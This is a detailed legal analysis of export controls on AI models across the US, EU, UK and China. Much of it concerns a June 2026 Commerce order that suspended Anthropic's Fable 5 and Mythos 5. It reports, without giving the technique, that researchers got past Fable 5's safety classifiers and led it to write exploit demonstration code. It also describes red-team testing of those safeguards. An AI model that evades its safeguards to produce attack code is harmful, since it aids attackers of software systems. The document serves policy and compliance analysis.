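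The written account of an attack can need more care than the model. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, a month before publication. The technology entry for code-breaking, 5E002, has no exemption for vulnerability disclosure like the one in 4E001. A laboratory sharing an unpublished attack across a border would therefore have to rely on the exclusion for fundamental research or on a licence exception for encryption items. If the laboratory found an attack on a cipher in everyday use and chose to keep the method secret, it would lose the research exclusion, and describing the method to a foreign colleague could require a licence.

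Some products relate to both groups of entries. For example, BIS's February 2022 guidance discusses penetration-testing software that commands intrusion software and that BIS had already classified under 5D002. A developer should check a model that specialises in hacking against both groups.

### Technology for weapons, chips and pathogens

The list also covers technology for making controlled things, including certain pathogens (1E001), chips (3E001) and military aircraft (9E610). The threshold can be low, because under BIS's note on "required", any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use counts, "regardless of significance".

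General-purpose weights are still a poor match for these entries. A model may be able to explain how to grow a listed virus, but it learned this along with chemistry, French grammar and tax law, and nobody can identify a portion of the weights that is peculiarly responsible for that ability. The case for control gets stronger when a developer trains a small model only on one company's production data. If a contractor adapts a model for military use, the entries for military items take priority over the rest of the list.

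An AI model can also fall under a software entry such as 4D090, which covers software "specially designed" or modified for developing or producing computers that contain advanced chips. An ordinary coding assistant is not covered, even if engineers use it to design such a computer, but a version trained on a manufacturer's private designs for that purpose might be.

An older entry, 4D993, describes abilities that coding models now have. It covers tools that check programs of more than 500,000 instructions and some software that writes source code automatically. It will seldom matter for a general model, because the control is light and the heading limits it to software "specially designed" for real-time processing equipment. A company that fine-tunes a general model for industrial control systems should still check the entry.

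### Outputs that are controlled when the model is not

A model that matches no control list entry can still produce information that does. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* bases this argument on the EAR and the State Department's arms regulations, which define controlled technical information by its content, whether an engineer or a program wrote it. A working design for a listed radar component is equally useful to a foreign military whether it appears in a chat window or a leaked document. On this view, a provider that shows such a design to a user abroad has exported it.

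The Law Reform Institute tested whether this was realistic, with help from an expert who used to analyse such questions for the State Department. It asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to get around their safeguards. In at least one weapons category, every model produced information that would probably be controlled under the arms regulations. The test is useful evidence, but it concerned the State Department's list, so it shows little about the EAR, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. Accuracy also matters legally, because wrong instructions are not responsible for achieving any controlled performance.

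The HAWK attack is better evidence on that point because the model produced a method that was not in the literature, and the demonstration code showed that it worked. A similar output in a controlled field would be hard to dismiss as a repetition of published facts.

The provider is the most likely exporter. Just Security concludes that the EAR's definition of an exporter, which depends on who controls the sending, describes a company that both develops a closed model and gives users access to it. The foreign user is the recipient. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so a provider couldn't escape liability simply because a user tricked the model. It is less clear who the exporter is when one company develops a model and another sells access to it, because the seller decides who gets an account but the developer may control the safeguards.

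Models learn largely from public material, and published information is outside the EAR, so many of their answers are outside it too. Just Security argues, however, that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. This argument is convincing for new results, but less so for a summary of three textbooks, where each fact remains public.

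Another good objection comes from the "required" test, which covers only information peculiarly responsible for a controlled item. Most technical answers would help someone make many different things, so they do not meet it. An explanation of how radar works is therefore outside the controls, but the exact production steps for a listed radar amplifier may be covered.

The practical objections are also serious. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of information, and whether a licence is needed also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can falsify. The same reply might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Blocking every subject on the control lists would make a model useless for much of engineering, and users could turn to Chinese models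 instead. Just Security therefore recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive fields and accept that filters will sometimes fail. These objections do not change the legal definition, and neither agency had issued authoritative guidance when the article was published.

Developers can do more to manage access by their own staff. Internal models may be more capable than released ones and have fewer safeguards, so a foreign employee could receive controlled information from one. Universities and defence companies handle similar risks with a technology control plan, which combines staff screening, access limits, training and logs.

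### How BIS adds an entry

BIS can use the 0Y521 series to quickly add items that appear nowhere else on the list, if they give the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage or if BIS wants to control them for foreign policy reasons. The Departments of Defense and State must agree. Software in the series has the code 0D521.

An item stays in the series for one year, and BIS can extend that period twice, by a year each time. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), which created the series, explained that the extensions give the United States and its partners time to agree on a shared control. BIS can extend the period further only if the Under Secretary who heads it finds that doing so is in the interest of national security or foreign policy.

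The one AI precedent is a control on software that analyses geospatial imagery, meaning pictures and measurements of the earth's surface. BIS (2020) imposed it on 6 January 2020 and required a licence for every destination except Canada. It applied only to software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used for images, and the software had to do four things:

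- let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface;
- adjust the marked examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network on the examples;
- use the trained network to find similar objects by matching their rotational patterns.

BIS's January 2022 rule extended the control for one year, and any further extension would need the Under Secretary's approval (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). The entry still appeared in the eCFR table in August 2026, but its expiry date is 6 January 2023 and the table records no later amendment. The software therefore became EAR99 on that date unless another entry describes it.

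The geospatial control was so specific that a developer could avoid it by removing one of the four features. A capable general model that recognises vehicles in satellite images without training by the user would do the same job but match almost none of the description. BIS could write a temporary entry for a frontier model more broadly. It could also write one even more narrowly, because the table allows it to identify an item by model number. If an entry named one version, it would be unclear whether the entry also covered the next.

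The usual route to a lasting control on a new technology is 50 U.S.C. § 4817, part of the Export Control Reform Act. Under this section, several agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, with a period for public comment. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad.

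If only one US company's model can do something dangerous, a control might delay other countries for a useful length of time. The case for a control becomes much weaker once several models can do it, and especially once a foreign developer publishes one, even though the danger has grown. Cremean argues that agencies have imposed so few software controls because many would be ineffective for reasons like these, and that future controls should be narrow. Section 4817 also allows interim controls, a power the Commerce Department controversially cited in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

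## Controls imposed by letter: the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has restricted a deployed frontier model only once, by sending a letter to one company rather than changing the control list. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to notify an exporter that it now needs a licence for particular items or transfers. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment period. BIS doesn't publish these letters, so other companies may never learn of them.

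Before June 2026, BIS had used the letters in the AI industry mainly for hardware. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), BIS has increasingly relied on them, and as recently as 2025 it sent some to the chip maker Nvidia about products bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that the chip letters usually concern specific customers who may be involved in weapons work, and that a broader public restriction often follows. By contrast, the letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 concerned every foreign person.

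### The launch and the shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few government and industry partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in critical systems before attackers found them. On 9 June it launched two successors, which share one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rated Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release.

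Fable 5's safety therefore depended heavily on its safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless material. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks.

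Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg later obtained a copy. *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), an account of the letter on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that Anthropic would have to apply for permission case by case and that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The title of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) indicates that he also warned of prosecution.

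Formally, the order imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, and Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no licence and no reliable way to tell in real time which users were foreign. Even a passport check would have misclassified some people, because the EAR don't treat lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online. The law firm Spencer Fane estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

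### Two accounts of the cause

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It had received only verbal evidence from the government, and it objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, after reviewing the Amazon report with the government. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had written code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts argued similarly in an open letter that Anthropic's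 models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models it tested, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the most detailed on-the-record account of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

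Other parts of the government's account rest on unnamed sources. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) cites Politico's report of tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials, including Lutnick. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate and that export controls were "a last resort". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also relies on an unnamed senior official. The government has neither confirmed nor denied a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

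Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker. Anthropic did not address the claim that it refused a request to withdraw the model in either of its statements, and the claim is undocumented.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith,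 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

Fable 5 remained under the full requirement. Commerce thus eased controls first on Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. That sequence is understandable because the annex listed the organizations that would have Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to anyone who signed up, so its safeguards had to work against all of them.

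Lutnick withdrew the rest of the requirement on 30 June, in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the wording, which covers both models and deemed exports. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupted ordinary coding work more often, and Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and within days some users were complaining about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

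| Date in 2026 | Licence requirement from the letters | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | The public (Fable 5); selected defenders (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Both models, for every foreign person | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | Fable 5 unchanged; Mythos 5 eased for listed organizations and Anthropic's staff | More than 100 US institutions (Mythos 5 only) |
| 30 June | None | The public from 1 July (Fable 5); a set of US organizations (Mythos 5) |

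Access to Mythos 5 stayed more restricted than the law now required (last row). Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with the government on when to readmit the programme's other partners, including foreign ones.

The withdrawal also came with conditions. Spencer Fane lists three commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to a hearing or an appeal. Presumably, a large gain in a later version's hacking ability could count as a change in circumstances, as could many other things.

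Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. The company promised designated government partners early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for government research.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The statute lists informing a person that they need a licence as an example of such a control, so a private letter is a legitimate form for one. However, as the text on FindLaw shows, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the process that includes public comment. If Commerce had not identified frontier models in this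 way, the provision is weak support for the letter. The statute requires identification first, even though waiting for public comments would arguably make interim controls of little use in an emergency.

The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, fits better. It belongs to a set of controls on military intelligence that BIS introduced in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, will obtain the item. Like other end-use controls, the provision covers EAR99 items, so Commerce did not have to classify the models before using it.

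Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

The order's worldwide reach is harder to defend. A government lawyer could argue that the country list limits where the feared use takes place, not where the export goes. For example, if goods sent to Canada were likely to move on to China, BIS could require a licence for the Canadian sale. This argument has some merit for a hosted model, because an account holder anywhere can share a password or pass on the answers. But access by every foreign person is hard to describe as "specific exports". The argument seems especially weak for a foreign engineer working in Anthropic's offices, and Commerce exempted those employees from the Mythos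 5 requirement after two weeks. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds regardless of country or end use.

Section 744.22 also applies only if there is an export, a reexport or a transfer to begin with. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights** are the clearest case, but a control on them would not reach customers of a hosted model. It would mainly affect foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to fix the safeguards.
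- **Dangerous outputs**, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as technology. That would justify blocking all foreign use only if the filters were failing to stop those outputs, which was the fact in dispute.
- **Access to the running model** is the broadest possibility. It conflicts with BIS's three cloud letters, under which using software on someone else's server is generally not an export.

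Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models by name and did not mention individual outputs. If BIS's old position on hosted services is correct, the letter could stop Anthropic from sending the weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff, but it could not stop a customer in Paris from querying the models. Anthropic still complied with the broader reading, understandably, because it would otherwise have risked prosecution over an unsettled definition.

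Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Those who analysed the letter's text were more doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay described the legal backing as novel and uncertain, and Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software, since so many people had access to Fable 5. But that exclusion fits a hosted model poorly, and hardly anyone had access to Mythos 5. Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been an easy substitute either. They can reach services, and the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred Treasury from using them against "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's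 output.

### Congress and the courts

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the questions as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). The members asked whether Commerce had followed the identification process for emerging technologies, what tests supported its finding on military intelligence, and whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers.

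Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed, among other things, that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion's own lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access. The case ended without a decision on whether hosted access is an export, so another company that received such a letter would have no ruling to rely on.

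At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement on its own, although the Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the company's licence applications.

Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI found the safeguards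 strong apart from one worrying gap, or if it changed its mind after further tests. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the evaluation.

Congress may settle the question of hosted access with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. The bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked this power, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

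*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders were preparing in early December to attach three other export control measures to the annual defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, concerns chip sales. The other two appear to be the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which are mentioned in a July report on the same plan, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act does not seem to be part of the package. Even if it became law, BIS would still have to write a rule or send a letter before a developer needed a licence for hosted access.

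### Capability, safeguards and trust

The June letter created a licence requirement without changing any list entry. The correct classification for the weights of Fable 5 was the same on 11 June, 13 June and 1 July. ECCN 4E091 was formally still on the list, but Commerce didn't rely on it. A compliance officer could have classified both models correctly on the morning of 12 June, and the company would still have been unable to serve any foreign users that night.

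The models' capability hadn't changed between 9 and 12 June either, and officials already knew a good deal about Fable 5 because the government had helped to test its safeguards before the launch. The new information in those three days was about how well the safeguards worked. The remedy also suggests that the safeguards were the immediate problem, because Commerce lifted the requirement after Anthropic trained a better classifier, and Anthropic did not report making the underlying model any worse at hacking.

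Capability was still a necessary part of the explanation, because Commerce would hardly have intervened over a bypass in a model that could do little harm. The order also covered Mythos 5, which was not the subject of the Amazon report. Officials may have reasoned that Fable 5 without safeguards is effectively Mythos 5 in public hands. The two share an underlying model, so that fear is reasonable for a complete bypass, but Anthropic's tests suggest that this bypass was far from complete.

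The government's account adds the company's response as a third factor. If Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5, a different answer might have avoided the letter. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't show that the security concern was insincere, but it makes the episode a poor guide to how capable another company's model would have to be to prompt a letter.

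Developers can infer that strong cyber capability makes a letter possible and that a reported failure of safeguards can make one urgent. An organization that repeats its assessment only when a model's test scores rise would have had no reason to repeat it on 12 June.

### Pressure on other developers

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on the same day that Commerce eased the requirement for Mythos 5. The company had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, limited the first release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling this limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the June executive order. The wider release followed in July.

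*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", but OpenAI described it as a request, and no licence requirement for GPT-5.6 is publicly known. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since its rival's main product had been offline for two weeks. Kessler made the connection in July, when he told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the voluntary process.

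No similar letter to another AI developer appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because BIS keeps such letters private, and the public learned of the June letter only because Anthropic announced it. Lutnick's withdrawal letter did not require Anthropic to warn customers about future restrictions. Spencer Fane therefore advises businesses that depend on a frontier model to seek a contract term requiring their supplier to tell them promptly if it receives an "is informed" letter or learns that one is likely.

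## How the rules differ in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

An organization that sends a model abroad must follow the export law of the place the model leaves from. If the model came from the United States, the EAR may also apply, even when a German company sends the weights from Berlin to São Paulo. Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have a control list entry that names AI models, so a capability gain affects a model's export status there mainly through older software entries and end-use controls. China proposed control list entries for large models in October 2026.

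### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its slow lists

The US, EU and UK control lists are similar because much of their content comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member states agree on common lists of military and dual-use items, and each then writes them into its own law. For example, entry 4D004, which covers hacking tools, has the same number and nearly the same wording on all three lists.

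In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* found that none of the main multilateral frameworks explicitly classified advanced AI as dual-use. Some covered software for developing weapons, so they might apply to a model indirectly.

Wassenaar decides by consensus, so one member can stop a new entry. Russia is a member and has blocked updates, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The process is slow even when everyone agrees. The EU's 2026 list reflects decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups took in 2025. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records that EU working papers on the list reached Vienna in January 2026 and, in revised form, in April. The Commission announced the update on 14 September, the Council and the European Parliament had two months to object, and the update took effect on 20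 November. Between January and November, Anthropic released Mythos Preview and its two successors, and the June order was issued and ended, so an entry based on what the best model could do in 2025 would have been badly out of date when it took effect.

States have got around the veto by adopting matching controls in national law. Hogan Lovells counts seven EU member states with national lists. A Commission white paper of January 2024 proposed moving blocked items onto the common EU list. The legal route is Article 17(1) of the EU regulation, which lets the Commission amend the list, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. In 2025 the Commission added items that the groups could not agree on unanimously but that the member states supported, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

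Governments have used this method mostly for chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, which change more slowly than AI models. It could also work for models and would avoid Russia's veto, but each government would still have to agree on a technical description and pass it into law. SIPRI has suggested new Wassenaar or EU entries for specific sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition, with parameters that would make training data and models easier to classify.

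### What an exporter in the EU checks

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 applies in every member state, though national authorities issue the licences. Annex I of the regulation is the common control list. Exporting a listed item from the EU always requires authorisation, as AEB's *Check your material master* stresses, whereas the US requirement depends on the destination and the reasons for control in the item's entry. General authorisations, which companies can use without applying for each sale, ease the EU requirement for destinations such as Japan and the United States.

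The November update added chipmaking equipment, certain integrated circuits, materials and technology for gas turbine compressors. The additions that AEB lists do not include AI models. Annex I has an old entry for "neural computers", 4A004, but it covers a type of hardware. The update also added certain information-security libraries, so a developer that packages a model with security software should reread that part. Otherwise, the entries most likely to apply to a more capable model are those for intrusion tools and code-breaking, which the EU shares with the United States.

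The regulation defines exporting to include making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU. A company that lets a customer in Brazil download weights from a server in Frankfurt has exported them. It is less clear whether letting the customer send prompts also makes the model "available". The EU has no general equivalent of the US deemed-export rule, so a Brazilian engineer can usually inspect the weights in Berlin without a licence, but would need to check whether taking a copy home requires one.

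**Article 4** can require a licence for unlisted items if they may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or their missiles, are for a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, or are for use as parts in illegally exported military equipment. The requirement applies when the authority informs the exporter of such a use. An exporter that already knows of one must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may lower the standard from knowledge to "grounds for suspecting", and a May 2026 notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) sets out such national measures. An exporter with offices in several member states therefore has to check the standard in each.

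A capability gain can change what the exporter knows about a sale, though it doesn't trigger Article 4 by itself. Suppose a French company sells a navigation model to a drone maker in an embargoed country. If the model can only plan delivery routes, the company has little reason to suspect a military use. If an update lets it guide a group of drones without a radio link, and the customer asks for that version, the company has to reconsider. "Military end-use" here mainly means building the item into military equipment or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment, so an army's use of a chatbot to write memos probably wouldn't count.

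**Article 5** covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning those "specially designed" to covertly monitor people through their data and communications. It generally excludes items for billing, marketing or network security. It applies when the items may be intended for "internal repression and/or the commission of serious violations of human rights" (quoted by SIPRI) or of international humanitarian law. Exporters must notify the authority if their own due diligence shows such an intended use. Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* calls this one of the few areas where the EU controls items that the United States does not.

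A general model usually isn't "specially designed" for surveillance, but a product built on it may be. For example, a speech model might become good enough to follow one person's voice through thousands of intercepted calls. If a company used the model to build a tool for that purpose and sold the tool to an interior ministry known for jailing journalists, the company would have to consider Article 5 even if no list entry described the tool.

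Under Article 9, a member state can add items that Annex I doesn't cover to a national control list for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 lets other member states require authorisation for items on that list. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, explains that the July 2026 compilation contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Spain's list includes quantum computers and surveillance systems, the Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment, and Finland's covers AI chips and related computers and technology. Lester mentions no entry for AI models. If Finland added one, Germany could require a licence to export such a model from Berlin without waiting for Annex I to change.

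The Commission is also evaluating the whole regulation, including Article 5. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* closed on 15 October 2026. The evaluation may eventually lead to rules on AI, but it changes nothing for exporters now.

### What an exporter in the UK checks

Great Britain kept the EU's previous dual-use regulation, No 428/2009, after Brexit and has amended it since. Annex I to that regulation is the dual-use list, and Schedule 2 to the Export Control Order 2008 is the military list. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) describes updates to both lists, covering the 2025 Wassenaar decisions and some advanced computing and chipmaking technology. The notice does not mention AI models. According to the later text in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), the changes were due to take effect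 on 1 December 2026, subject to parliamentary procedure.

The same regulations amend the country schedule to widen the controls on Haiti and narrow those on the Central African Republic. They also revoke a general authorisation, GEA001, which existing users must replace with an open general licence by 1 April 2027. Exports from Northern Ireland still follow the EU framework, so a company with offices in Belfast and London has to use both systems.

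Because Britain kept the older regulation, it has the three end-use controls now in Article 4 of the EU version but not the cyber-surveillance rule in Article 5. A British company selling the voice-tracking tool would therefore start with different questions. But Britain widened its military end-use control in 2022. The government can now tell an exporter that it needs a licence for unlisted items that armed forces, police or security services may use in an embargoed destination, and it treats China as one for this purpose. This resembles an "is informed" letter, though the UK power depends on the destination and the user.

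### When US rules follow a model abroad

If a London bank holds a private copy of an American developer's weights, that copy is still subject to the EAR. Sending it to the bank's Singapore office is a "reexport", so the bank has to check US rules as well as British ones. If the weights are EAR99, that transfer usually won't need a US licence. But the bank would need one to send them to many organizations on the Entity List, even if UK law allowed it. The EAR's restrictions on supporting weapons programmes also apply to American citizens who work for a foreign company.

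A letter is harder to apply to foreign holders of model weights. The June order covered reexports and in-country transfers, but BIS addressed it to Anthropic. The letter alone probably would not have bound a foreign company that already had a copy of the weights, though the company would have been unwise to pass them on without asking BIS.

A model fine-tuned abroad may be a foreign-made item that contains US content. BIS generally claims authority over such items if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, or 10 per cent for destinations such as Iran and Cuba. Controlled content is content that would itself need a licence for that destination, so EAR99 weights normally don't count towards the threshold for a sale to Brazil. If BIS created a list entry that required a licence to export the original model to Brazil, a German company's fine-tuned version could come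 under US authority for sales there without any further change to the model. The value of the original weights inside a fine-tuned copy is hard to determine, but they would probably account for most of the copy's value.

BIS also has foreign direct product rules, which can apply to items made with certain US technology even if they have no US content. BIS used this approach to claim control over model weights trained abroad on controlled chips, but that claim ended when ECCN 4E091 did.

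Because published weights are outside the EAR, a European company that downloads an American open-weight model and fine-tunes it in Europe usually needs to consider only European law.

### The same model from Boston, Berlin and London

Suppose three security companies, in Boston, Berlin and London, each fine-tune the same American open-weight model on the same exploits until it can break into most office routers. None of them publishes its version, and all three sell their weights to the same private Brazilian firm, which tests banks' networks with their permission. All three versions probably match 4D004 as modified software.

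| Sent from | List that applies | Likely result for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | US Commerce Control List, 4D004 | License Exception ACE probably removes the need to apply |
| Berlin | Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, 4D004 | The company needs a licence from the German authority |
| London | Annex I to the UK's version of Regulation 428/2009, 4D004 | The company needs a licence, unless an open general licence covers both the item and Brazil |

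The Boston company may be able to send the weights once it has checked the conditions of ACE. The Berlin company has to wait, because the EU's general authorisation for friendly countries doesn't extend to Brazil. The classification is the same in all three places but the authorisation rules differ, so a multinational that copies only the entry number from its American files would get the wrong answer in Germany.

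If the starting model had been a private copy of an American developer's weights, the Berlin and London companies would also need to check the EAR. If all the companies had sold the original general-purpose model instead of the fine-tuned one, probably none of them would find a matching entry, and they would go straight to the end-use controls.

### China's proposed entries for large models

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, separate from its controls on dual-use goods. The version in force, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), dates from July 2025. Its AI entries cover functions such as voice interfaces and personalised recommendations based on data analysis, which are narrower than those of a frontier model.

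On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". The prohibition would also cover AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. An analyst quoted by the state-run newspaper said that "core" large models would be prohibited and "important" ones restricted.

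These categories depend more on a model's training data and users than on its test scores. If a Chinese developer's model became much better at hacking, it would not obviously move from the restricted list to the prohibited one, but fine-tuning it on sensitive state data might move it. Capability still influenced the proposal. The commerce ministry cited the danger of AI that generates and mutates malicious code to attack infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

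The draft exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through an API, the interface through which other programs use a hosted model. China would treat hosted access much as BIS did in its three cloud letters, and quite differently from the June 2026 order on Fable 5.

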